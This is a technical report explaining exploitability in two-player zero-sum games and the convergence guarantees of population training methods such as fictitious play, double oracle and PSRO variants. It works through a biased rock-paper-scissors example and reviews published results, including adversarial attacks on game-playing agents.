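# Provable non-exploitability in population-trained game-playing agents, and what league training leaves unproved

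## What it means for a game-playing agent to be unexploitable

A game-playing agent is unexploitable if no opponent, however strong and however well it knows the agent's habits, can push the agent's average result below what perfect play would secure. Game theory gives this notion an exact definition, supported by a theorem, for two players with strictly opposed interests. The notion matters in machine learning because of population-based training, a family of methods that train an agent against a growing set of other agents. Some of these methods provably approach unexploitable play. The design behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, is based on the same idea but has no such proof.

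Evaluators usually judge a finished agent by its match record. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online war game in which armies move over a partly hidden grid, and ran it for two months on the game's public ladder. It came first in all ten weekly standings, won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5%), and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Straka and colleagues call the agent superhuman based on these records and recomputed ratings. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) calls its agent for the board game Stratego superhuman based on a large win over the most decorated human player in the game's history. Such results show that an agent came out ahead of everyone it met, but they leave open whether anyone can guarantee that no opponent will beat it.

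### The value of a game

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A policy, written $\pi$, is a complete rule for playing: given everything the player has observed so far, it fixes the next move, or the odds of each possible move. A mixed strategy, written $\sigma$, is a probability distribution over policies, from which the player draws one before each game. Let $u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ be player 1's expected payoff; player 2 then expects $-u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$. A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given, fixed opponent strategy:

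$$BR(\sigma_2)=\arg\max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1,\sigma_2).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing only its own strategy:

$$u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^*)\le u(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)\le u(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2)\quad\text{for all }\sigma_1,\sigma_2.$$

The value of the game, $v$, is the expected payoff that player 1 can secure against any opponent (player 2 can secure $-v$):

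$$v=\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2}u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1}u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

On the left side, player 1 commits to a strategy and player 2 responds to it; on the right side, the order is reversed. Committing first can never help, so the left side is at most the right side. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that the two sides are equal when each player has finitely many policies and may mix them. Any game with finitely many possible moves and a limit on its length meets that condition. Some games with infinitely many policies have no value.

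The protection that an equilibrium strategy gives follows in two steps. Player 2 cannot gain by leaving the equilibrium, so $\sigma_1^*$ earns player 1 at least $u(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$ against every opponent, and $v$ is therefore at least that large. By the same reasoning $\sigma_2^*$ holds player 1 to at most $u(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$, so $v$ can be no larger. The two numbers coincide, and a player who uses $\sigma_1^*$ gets $v$ or better against anyone. The opponent may even know $\sigma_1^*$ in full, as long as it does not know which policy the player has drawn for the next game. (With a third player at the table the argument breaks down.)

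Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this:

$$e(\sigma_1)=v-\min_{\sigma_2}u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

Zero means unexploitable. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) has the same quantity from the other side of the table, as the opponent's best-response payoff minus its equilibrium payoff. Many papers report instead one figure for a pair of policies, one per seat. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use

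$$\text{expl}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{\pi_1'}u(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}u(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big],$$

which is the average of the two seats' shortfalls. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out, the value cancels when one adds the two seats together, so an evaluator can compute the figure without knowing $v$. The price is that an average can hide a lopsided agent. A reported 0.05 is compatible with one flawless seat and another that gives away 0.1.

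An unexploitable agent can still lose individual games, because the guarantee concerns its average result over many games. It can also lose on average when the game favors the other seat. In 3x3 Dark Hex, a small board game with hidden moves, Rudolph and colleagues give the first player an equilibrium value of 1, the largest possible, so a flawless second player loses every game to a flawless first player. An unexploitable agent can expect at least a tie overall only if it plays each seat half the time. Exploitability is also a poor measure of general strength. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable.

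### Biased rock-paper-scissors

A small game shows most of what can go wrong. In this variant of rock-paper-scissors, the usual winner wins only some of the time: paper beats rock in 60% of games, scissors beats paper in 70%, and rock beats scissors in 90%. Identical moves tie, and a tie counts as half a win. The payoff is the win rate minus one half, which makes the game zero-sum. Its value is 0 because both players have the same options.

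Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Its expected payoff is $0.1p-0.4s$ against rock, $0.2s-0.1r$ against paper and $0.4r-0.2p$ against scissors. An unexploitable mixture must keep all three payoffs at zero or above. Setting each to zero gives $p=4s$ and $r=2s$, so the equilibrium is rock 2/7, paper 4/7, scissors 1/7. Paper gets the most weight even though its win is worth the least, because it beats rock, whose win is worth the most.

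| Strategy | Win rate against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 50% | 40% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Always paper | 60% | 50% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Always scissors | 10% | 70% | 50% | 0.4 |
| One third each | 40% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 0.1 |
| 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Each exploitability is one half minus the lowest win rate in the row. An opponent who always plays rock beats the uniform mixture in 60% of games, the same rate at which paper beats a player who always plays rock, so randomizing helps only in the right proportions. Some randomness is still necessary to secure the value of the game, because the best a player can secure with a single fixed move is −0.1, by playing rock.

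### Ratings and win records

The game is non-transitive because paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, yet scissors loses to rock. In such a game, a player's win record depends heavily on which opponents it faced. On a ladder where nine in ten players always play paper and the rest always play rock, a newcomer who always plays scissors wins 64% of its games and ranks first. The equilibrium player wins 50% and ranks in the middle, although it is the only player that no opponent can exploit and always playing scissors is the most exploitable strategy in the table above.

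Elo, the rating system best known from chess, cannot repair this. It gives each player one number $f$ and, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write it, models the chance that $a$ beats $b$ as

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(f(a)-f(b))}},\qquad \alpha>0.$$

For Elo to predict that paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, it must rate scissors highest and rock lowest. It then predicts that scissors usually beats rock, when in fact scissors loses nine games in ten. The ratings still settle, but *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when results don't fit a single scale, the long-run ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports that near-copies of one agent can shift the ratings too. It also gives an example in which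 agent C beats both A and B most of the time, A beats only B, and Elo rates A and C equal.

Cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors can include superhuman agents in serious games, although there is evidence that suggests they should matter least among the best players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) pictures a game as a spinning top whose height is transitive strength and whose width is the number of cycles at that level. In records of human chess, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) puts the widest part at about 1300 to 1700 Elo, well below master level. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings. The same opponents lose to human amateurs,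 who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle. A tournament limited to strong players could therefore miss the opponent that exploits the best agent.

### How self-play goes round in circles

Self-play is the simplest way to train a game-playing agent without human opponents. The agent repeatedly learns to beat its current version. In biased rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, and these versions beat their predecessors 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A chart of these win rates would show success at every step, even though exploitability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4 and then returns to 0.1. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute this failure to a hidden assumption of transitivity, that a version which beats its predecessor also beats everything the predecessor could beat.

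Learning in small steps does not by itself remove the problem. Policy-gradient methods nudge a network's move probabilities towards whatever has been winning. They can represent mixed strategies, but Rudolph and colleagues note that the plain versions generally cycle, diverge or become chaotic in self-play. Across 7,000 training runs on five games, the same researchers found that well-tuned policy-gradient methods with a term rewarding randomness ended up less exploitable, on the whole, than the fictitious-play and double-oracle methods they tested. Self-play therefore need not cycle in practice, but the evidence for these agents' lower exploitability comes from measuring them after training, on games small enough to measure, and the researchers do not generalise it to all such games.

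The obvious remedy is to keep the old versions. A population is the set of saved policies that serve as opponents for new ones. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a higher-level game in which a player's move is to pick a policy from the population. This report calls this the restricted game. The meta-strategy is the mixed strategy over the population against which the next policy trains. The weights in this mixture matter as much as which policies are saved. An agent that saved rock, paper and scissors and sampled them equally would have an exploitability of 0.1, no better than rock alone. Double oracle and its neural-network descendant PSRO get their weights by solving the restricted game.

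A population can also give a misleading picture of which policies are strong. If it holds only rock and paper, paper looks better in every respect, and the solution of the restricted game is to always play paper. Scissors then wins 70% of games against that policy. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a policy that appears dominated may belong to a cycle of which the population contains only a part, as rock does here until scissors is added. Without further assumptions about the game, no amount of play inside the population reveals what is missing from it.

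### Four claims behind one word

"Provably unexploitable" can mean at least four things: that a training method converges in the limit, that it reaches a given exploitability after a stated amount of work, that one finished agent has an exploitability below some number, or that nobody has yet found an attacker that beats the agent. These claims are easy to confuse, but they require quite different evidence.

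Convergence in the limit is a property of a procedure. In fictitious play, where each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones, the exploitability of the average tends to zero. This result doesn't specify how many rounds are needed, so it guarantees nothing about an agent saved after a given round. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives a seemingly stronger argument that double oracle must stop, because the game has finitely many deterministic policies and each round must add a new one until the equilibrium is found. But a game in which a player makes $k$ yes-or-no choices in a row, seeing nothing along the way, already has $2^k$ deterministic policies, so this limit on the number of rounds can be too large to reach in practice.

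A bound after a stated amount of work limits exploitability after $T$ rounds, and it can hold long before the procedure converges. Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which one player picks a string of $k$ bits and the other tries to guess it. After $2t$ rounds of double oracle, neither player can gain more than $1/t$ by deviating, so 200 rounds bring the possible gain down to 0.01 for strings of any length. Reaching the exact equilibrium takes a number of rounds exponential in $k$. The bound is useful if a gain of 0.01 is acceptable, but it assumes exact best responses, which a neural network trained for each round may not supply. For other games, Zhang and Sandholm prove that even a rough approximation can take exponentially many rounds.

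An evaluator can bound how exploitable a finished agent is by fixing the agent and proving that no opponent can gain more than a certain amount against it. The method is the same whether the agent came from self-play, a population or a hand-written table. When the game is small enough, a computer can calculate the exact best response. Rudolph and colleagues do so in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for games with 6 to 27 million distinct situations a player can face. A bound of this kind answers the evaluator's question most directly, but it is also the hardest to obtain for large games. Timbers and colleagues describe the calculation as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and out of reach for no-limit hold'em, with about $10^{160}$, or Go, with about $10^{170}$.

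In larger games researchers fall back on attackers, policies trained to beat one frozen agent. *NashPG* (2025) has both kinds of evidence side by side: exact exploitability for small poker and board games, and for the larger environments an attacker trained from scratch for 10,000 updates. The two do not measure the same thing. Any attacker $\pi_2$ gives a lower bound,

$$e(\sigma_1)\ge v-u(\sigma_1,\pi_2),$$

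because the worst opponent does at least as much damage as this one. An attacker that wins therefore refutes a claim of unexploitability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a refutation for the fighting game Street Fighter, where a trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against agents from every method on trial, league training and PSRO included. Human testers also beat the agents they faced fairly consistently, with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks. With evenly matched sides, any win rate above one half proves that exploitability is above zero; how far above depends on the rate.

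A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. An agent that always plays rock never drops below 50% in a test against rock and scissors, because the test leaves out paper. Even a search that finds a weakness can underestimate it. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a poker player that always calls, whose weakness they could calculate exactly. The attacker found losses of 1.61 big blinds per game, summed over both seats, but the true figure was 2.33. If training misses almost a third of the possible losses for a player that never folds or raises, a failed attack on a subtler agent offers little reassurance. The Generals.io agent's ladder record is even weaker evidence, since most of its opponents were trying to win games against whomever they met and had no particular reason to spend two months looking for a strategy that beats it.

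## Population training methods that come with a convergence proof

A failed attack does little to prove that an agent is unexploitable, but game theorists have proved that several population training methods lead to unexploitable play. Each method repeatedly computes a best response to some mixture of the policies saved so far, then saves that response. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the mixture, which determines what can be proved about the result. The proofs cover two-player zero-sum games in which each player has finitely many deterministic policies, and they assume a best-response oracle, a procedure that returns an exact best response in every round.

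### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player best-responds in every round to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Write $\beta_i^s$ for the policy that player $i$ uses in round $s$. The averages and the next policies are

$$\sigma_i^t=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}\beta_i^s,\qquad \beta_1^{t+1}\in BR(\sigma_2^t),\qquad \beta_2^{t+1}\in BR(\sigma_1^t).$$

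The average $\sigma_i^t$ is a mixed strategy in which the player draws one of the past rounds at random and uses the policy from that round. A policy that was the best response in many rounds is therefore drawn more often, which lets fictitious play approach an uneven mixture such as the equilibrium of biased rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose both players start that game with rock. They then play paper three times, scissors twice, and rock for at least eight rounds. The exploitability of the average is 0.1 after round 1, 0.033 after round 3, 0.083 after round 6 and 0.036 after round 14, so it falls overall but not steadily. The runs get longer because each new round shifts the average by less than the one before. The newest policy never improves, because it is always a single move and no single move has an exploitability below 0.1.

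Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play converge. As Moon (2026) states the result in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, the pair of averages in any finite zero-sum game approaches the set of equilibria, whatever the players' initial beliefs and however they choose between equally good responses. The averages need not approach any particular equilibrium. In one of Moon's examples, player 1 has two policies and the opponent has three. Player 1's first policy scores 1 against the opponent's first policy and 0 against the second, player 1's second policy does the reverse, and both score 1/4 against the third. Any mixture that puts between 1/4 and 3/4 on player 1's first policy guarantees 1/4 and is unexploitable. Moon proves that in games of this kind player 1's average never settles, under any tie-breaking rule, if the player starts without prior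 beliefs. Exploitability still tends to zero, but a developer can't wait for the average to stop moving as a sign that training is finished.

Recent results on how fast fictitious play converges have been discouraging. Researchers usually measure progress by the duality gap, the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. Robinson's argument implies that for players with $m$ and $n$ policies, the gap after $t$ rounds is at most a constant times $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. With ten policies each, the exponent is $-1/18$, so halving this bound takes $2^{18}$ (about 262,000) times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$, at which halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

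In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play converges at the rate Karlin conjectured. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, shows that when ties are broken in a fixed order, play consists of runs of a single move lasting 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on rounds. After $t=9k^2$ rounds, the best reply to all past play would have earned $2k$ points in total, if a win is worth 1. The exploitability of the average strategy is therefore $2k/9k^2=2/(3\sqrt t)$. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 4,400 rounds.

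Daskalakis and Pan (2014) gave the first counterexample to the conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*. In their game, each player picks one of $n$ options, and player 1 scores only if the two picks match. The gap can shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$, but only if the many ties between equally good responses are broken in whatever way slows the process most. In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved that a fixed tie-breaking rule restores the $t^{-1/2}$ rate in games of this matching type. They thought the counterexample had not settled the matter, and argued that a more precise version of the conjecture was probably true.

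Wang constructed a game with ten policies per player in which fictitious play's gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$, even though no ties occur after the first round. The game contains three copies of rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs between the copies chosen so that play in one undoes the progress made in the others. Fictitious play stays in one copy for about $t^{2/3}$ rounds, then moves to the next and begins there almost from scratch. After on the order of $k^3$ rounds, the best reply's total gain is about $k^2$. Dividing that gain by the number of rounds gives a gap of order $1/k$, which is $t^{-1/3}$.

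Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, turned this into a way to build games in which fictitious play converges at arbitrarily slow polynomial rates. They take a game whose gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$ and leave its payoffs unchanged. They add one policy that becomes the best response at the end of a long stretch of play, and $2(k+1)$ policies that restore the relative scores so that another, longer stretch can begin. The enlarged game has a gap of order $t^{-1/(k+1)}$, and the step can be repeated. Starting from rock-paper-scissors, they reach $t^{-1/4}$ with 20 policies per player and $t^{-1/8}$ with 76. In the larger game, cutting the gap to a tenth eventually takes a hundred million times as many rounds. No single positive exponent therefore holds for all zero-sum games, even without ties. They also had the construction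 checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

These games were constructed to make convergence slow. Weighted versions of rock-paper-scissors keep the $t^{-1/2}$ rate if both players start the same way and break ties the same way, but nobody has a general description of which games keep that rate. Convergence is also slow partly because play proceeds in discrete rounds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a 1998 result by Harris that an idealised continuous-time version converges at a rate of $1/T$.

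### Double oracle

Fictitious play never discards a poor early choice; it only dilutes it. Double oracle recomputes the mixture from scratch in each round. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced it for games that are too large to write down as a table of payoffs. (For smaller games a linear program finds an equilibrium directly, and no population is necessary.) With $P_1$ and $P_2$ as the two players' populations, the procedure is:

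```
start P1 and P2 with one policy each
repeat:
    (s1, s2) = equilibrium of the restricted game on P1 and P2
    b1 = best response to s2 among ALL of player 1's policies
    b2 = best response to s1 among ALL of player 2's policies
    high = u(b1, s2)
    low  = u(s1, b2)
    if high - low <= epsilon: return (s1, s2)
    add b1 to P1 and b2 to P2
```

The two numbers bracket the value of the game. Player 1 can't earn more than `high` against `s2`, so the value is at most `high`. Player 1 earns at least `low` with `s1` against anyone, so the value is at least `low`:

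$$u(\sigma_1,\beta_2)\le v\le u(\beta_1,\sigma_2).$$

The duality gap is the difference between one player's payoffs when each player in turn switches to a best response. Neither player's exploitability can exceed it, so a developer who stops double oracle early still has an upper bound on exploitability, provided the two best responses are exact. Fictitious play also computes best responses to the average strategies, so it offers the same check, but its averages improve much more slowly in bad cases.

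Double oracle must stop because each player has only finitely many deterministic policies, and every iteration with a positive gap adds at least one new policy. Let $w$ be the value of the restricted game. No policy already in player 1's population earns more than $w$ against $\sigma_2$, and none in player 2's holds $\sigma_1$ below $w$. If the gap is positive, then either $\beta_1$ earns more than $w$ against $\sigma_2$ or $\beta_2$ holds $\sigma_1$ below $w$, so at least one of the two is new. When no new policies remain, the gap is zero and the restricted equilibrium is an equilibrium of the full game.

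This argument does not depend on the starting population. *CAP-DO* (2026), a variant in which a trained model proposes the starting policies, uses the same proof and states the bound explicitly. The number of additions is at most the number of policies the two players have in the full game, minus the number they started with. In biased rock-paper-scissors with one starting move each, that is at most four additions. For games with sequences of moves, Zhang and Sandholm's exponential lower bounds rule out a small limit in general.

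In practice, double oracle often stops long before every policy has entered the population. McMahan and colleagues tested it on a robot that must cross a cluttered hall to a goal while an adversary places a hidden sensor. The robot's policies are paths, and its best response to any mixture of sensor positions is a shortest path, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds exactly, so the proof's conditions held in full. Double oracle needed between 14 and 47 rounds on seven versions of the problem. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, it took 18 seconds, while a linear program covering the whole game took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory. On the smallest problem, the times were 1.9 and 57 seconds. Most paths never entered the population because no sensible mixture of sensor positions makes a long detour worthwhile.

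### PSRO and the choice of meta-strategy

StarCraft and poker have no equivalent of Dijkstra's algorithm, so *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the exact oracle with reinforcement learning and called the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. PSRO begins with a policy that moves at random. In each round, the developer plays the saved policies against one another to estimate a table of average payoffs, and a solver turns that table into a meta-strategy for each player. A new network then trains against opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy, one per game, and joins the population. Because the saved opponents no longer change, the new network faces an ordinary single-learner problem, and the developer can use any reinforcement learning algorithm to train it.

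Lanctot and colleagues point out that several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in the meta-strategy. Putting all the weight on the latest saved policy gives iterated best response, which cycles on rock-paper-scissors. Weighting every saved policy equally gives fictitious play, and using an equilibrium of the restricted game gives double oracle. Putting all the weight on the policy still in training gives plain self-play. The label "PSRO" alone therefore doesn't imply a convergence result, and anyone relying on a proof needs to know which meta-strategy solver the developer used.

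The solvers that Lanctot and colleagues tried do not quite match either proof. They worried that a policy trained against an equilibrium mixture learns nothing about situations that the mixture never produces, and so may play badly in them. Their solvers, including projected replicator dynamics, therefore give each policy a probability of at least $\gamma/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of saved policies and $\gamma$ sets the amount of exploration. This may well produce more robust agents, but the resulting mixture is generally no longer an equilibrium of the restricted game, and the stopping argument for double oracle requires an equilibrium. They also built a parallel version that trains many policies at once against slightly outdated copies of each other, which they describe as an approximation to PSRO.

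PSRO is double oracle when its meta-strategy is the restricted equilibrium and its payoffs and oracle are exact, so it stops for the same reason. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) extends that guarantee to a scheme that explores and then selects new policies. The payoff table alone makes these conditions hard to meet, because a hundred policies per side make 10,000 pairings and simulated games only estimate the payoff of each. Whether any of the guarantee holds when the oracle is a neural network is a separate question.

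### Rates from online learning

Developers usually run an iterative solver on the restricted game for a while and stop before reaching an exact solution. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) argue in *Virtual Double Oracle* that such training is better described as online learning over a growing set of policies than as a series of solved games. This view also gives convergence rates.

The key quantity is regret: how much more a player would have earned over $T$ rounds by using the best single policy in hindsight. If both players have low regret, their average strategies are hard to exploit, because

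$$e(\bar\sigma_1)+e(\bar\sigma_2)\le\frac{\text{Regret}_1+\text{Regret}_2}{T}.$$

Multiplicative weights is a standard way to keep regret low. After each round, the player multiplies every policy's weight by $\exp(\eta\times\text{payoff})$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate, and plays each policy in proportion to its weight. With $K$ policies known from the start and payoffs between −1 and 1, regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$. For 50 policies, about 3,100 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

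Online double oracle applies this to a population that grows as the oracle finds new responses. Each time a policy is added, the weights are reset to equal. The gap is of order $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, where $k$ is the larger player's final population size. Much of the gap comes from these restarts, which discard what the players had learned. Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving each new policy the weight it would have had if it had been present from the first round. This takes little computation because payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, so a policy's total payoff over all past rounds equals the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average mixture. If two policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new policy gets a weight of 3, the player uses them 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the time, whereas a restart would give each a third.

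The new bound on the gap is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2ck}{T}},$$

provided that the total cost of inserting policies is at most $c$ per policy. Wang and colleagues support that condition with measurements but do not prove it. With $c=1$ and 50 policies it takes 40,000 rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.1, against 3,100 for a player who knew the same 50 policies in advance.

A more serious restriction is that the bound counts only deviations to policies in the final population. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper would score zero exploitability if the population lacked scissors. The bound applies to the full game only when the oracle has searched for better responses to the final averages and found none outside the population. In experiments on small matrix games, poker variants and the bidding game Goofspiel, Wang and colleagues got substantially lower exploitability in limited time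 with a well-chosen discount on the reconstructed history than with the full history, because the undiscounted weights tend to concentrate on too few policies.

### Why exploitability can rise, and how to stop it

Double oracle's convergence proof covers only the round in which the algorithm terminates, and exploitability can rise before then. In biased rock-paper-scissors, for example, a population that starts with only rock first adds paper as the best response. The restricted equilibrium then moves entirely to paper, and exploitability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 before adding scissors brings it down to zero. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) shows that the increase from one round to the next can be arbitrarily large. This matters in practice because developers of agents for large games always stop before the algorithm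 terminates, so the agent they end up with may be more exploitable than the one they started from.

The fault lies in how double oracle picks the mixture. It solves a game in which the opponent, too, may use only saved policies. Anytime double oracle, which McAleer and colleagues propose instead, restricts one player at a time and lets the opponent use anything:

$$\sigma_1=\arg\max_{\sigma\in\Delta(P_1)}\ \min_{\pi_2}\,u(\sigma,\pi_2),$$

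where $\Delta(P_1)$ is the set of mixtures over player 1's population and $\pi_2$ ranges over all of player 2's policies. The exploitability of this mixture is the population exploitability, the lowest that any mixture of the saved policies can achieve. With a fraction $r$ of rock and $1-r$ of paper, a player in the biased game earns $-0.1r$ against paper and $0.6r-0.2$ against scissors, and at least zero against rock. The worse of the first two is best when they are equal, at $r=2/7$. The exploitability is then $0.1\times2/7$, or about 0.029.

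| Population | Double oracle plays | Exploitability | Anytime double oracle plays | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 0.1 | Rock | 0.1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | 0.2 | 2/7 rock, 5/7 paper | 0.029 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 | 0 | 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 | 0 |

If a method only adds policies, population exploitability can never rise, because every mixture available in one round is still available in the next. McAleer and colleagues give a second example, a game with three strategies in which exploitability summed over both players rises from 2 to 4 under double oracle and falls from 2 to 4/3 under the anytime version.

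Anytime double oracle must add a best response that is not yet in the population whenever there is one. Against 2/7 rock and 5/7 paper, for example, both paper and scissors are best responses, and a method that added paper again would be stuck. When neither player has a new best response to add, the method has found an equilibrium. To see why, suppose player 1's mixture guarantees at least $w_1$ against every policy and player 2's holds player 1 to at most $w_2$, so that $w_1\le v\le w_2$. Player 1's game against an unrestricted opponent has an equilibrium in which the opponent uses only best responses. By assumption these are all in player 2's population, so some mixture of player 2's saved policies holds every policy in player 1's population to at most $w_1$. By the same reasoning, some mixture of player 1's saved policies earns at least $w_2$ against every policy in player 2's population.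 When these two mixtures play each other, player 1 gets at most $w_1$ and at least $w_2$, so $w_1=w_2$ and both players' original mixtures are unexploitable.

Finding the least exploitable mixture requires solving a game in which one side can use any policy, which is infeasible when the game is large. Anytime PSRO approximates the solution. In each round, a reinforcement learner trains continually against the player's current mixture, while the player adjusts the mixture's weights against that learner using a low-regret method such as multiplicative weights. If the learner were an exact best response at every step, the mixture's exploitability after $n$ adjustments would be at most the regret divided by $n$. With enough adjustments to bring each restricted game within $\epsilon$ of its solution, exploitability rises by at most $2\epsilon$ from one round to the next. In their experiments,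 McAleer and colleagues update the learner only a few steps at a time, and they acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee for speed.

### Adding stochastic policies

Exploitability that never rises may still take a very long time to fall. Consider a larger rock-paper-scissors with $n$ moves in a circle, where each move beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. If $n$ is odd, only the equal mixture of all $n$ moves is unexploitable, so a method that adds one deterministic policy at a time has to add every move. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a six-move version to make this point. The claim that every move is needed is slightly too strong when $n$ is even, because an equal mixture of every second move is also unexploitable. But double oracle started from a single move still adds moves in order round the circle, and cannot stop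 before it has five of the six.

Self-play PSRO adds two policies per round for each player: the usual best response, and a stochastic policy meant to resemble an equilibrium strategy. During the round, the opponent's learner trains against the player's mixture, which already includes the stochastic policy. At the same time, the stochastic policy trains against the opponent's learner, and a low-regret method adjusts the mixture's weights. When the round ends, the average of the stochastic policy over its training joins the population. The stochastic policy learns from games that the other policies have already played, so it needs extra computation but no extra experience.

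The stochastic policy can help even when it is quite rough. In biased rock-paper-scissors, a population might start with rock, then add paper as the best response and the uniform mixture as the stochastic policy. The uniform mixture has an exploitability of 0.1 by itself, but combining one part rock, three parts paper and three parts uniform gives the exact equilibrium of 2/7 rock, 4/7 paper and 1/7 scissors. The population can therefore produce the equilibrium after one round of additions, before pure scissors has been added.

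There is no proof that the extra policy in self-play PSRO comes near an equilibrium, and McAleer and colleagues call their way of training it unprincipled. The method's provable guarantees come from the best responses it adds alongside that policy, so the case for self-play PSRO is mainly experimental. In the 2024 paper, McAleer and colleagues compare it with PSRO and anytime PSRO on three matrix games: a 50-move rock-paper-scissors, a table of results between policies for the board game Hex, and the final table of results between the policies in AlphaStar's population, which is a much simpler game than StarCraft itself. They simulated learning in these games by moving a policy part of the way towards an exact best response at each step, and self-play PSRO did far better than both alternatives.

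The next experiments used learned best responses in small games with sequences of moves: Leduc poker (a simplified poker game with 9,457 states), a tiny version of Battleship (1,573 states) and rock-paper-scissors repeated four times (9,841 states). The 2022 preprint also lists a small Goofspiel with 18,426 states. When the methods learned with lookup tables and had the same amount of experience per round, self-play PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO and anytime PSRO in the 2024 paper's three games, from the first round on. It also had an early advantage with neural networks on Liar's Dice, a small Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors. After five training rounds on repeated rock-paper-scissors, the averaged stochastic policies had much more weight in the mixture than the best responses, which suggests that they produced the gain.

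Anytime PSRO mostly kept its exploitability from rising much, but its results in the tiny Battleship varied more than those of plain PSRO. McAleer and colleagues suspect that the rounds were too short for the weights to settle. Self-play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO and can even get slightly worse, since the mixture has to adjust to a policy that keeps changing. Switching to anytime PSRO after some rounds would help, but the researchers have no principled way to choose when. All these games are tiny even compared with those in which Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents for large games.

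### Mixing at every decision

All the methods so far mix policies once, before the game begins. In a game with many decisions, this leaves many combinations of the population's moves unused. Suppose a coin toss that both players see decides whether they play biased or ordinary rock-paper-scissors, again with a payoff of the win rate minus one half. A deterministic policy picks a move for each case, so there are nine such policies. Double oracle, started from rock in both cases, adds paper in both and then scissors in both. The population now contains every move for each case but only three of the nine policies, and the same weights apply to both games even though their equilibria differ. The restricted equilibrium puts 7/22 on rock, 9/22 on paper and 6/22 on scissors. An opponent who plays rock in the biased game and scissors in the ordinary one gains about 0.057 per game, so double oracle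 has to continue.

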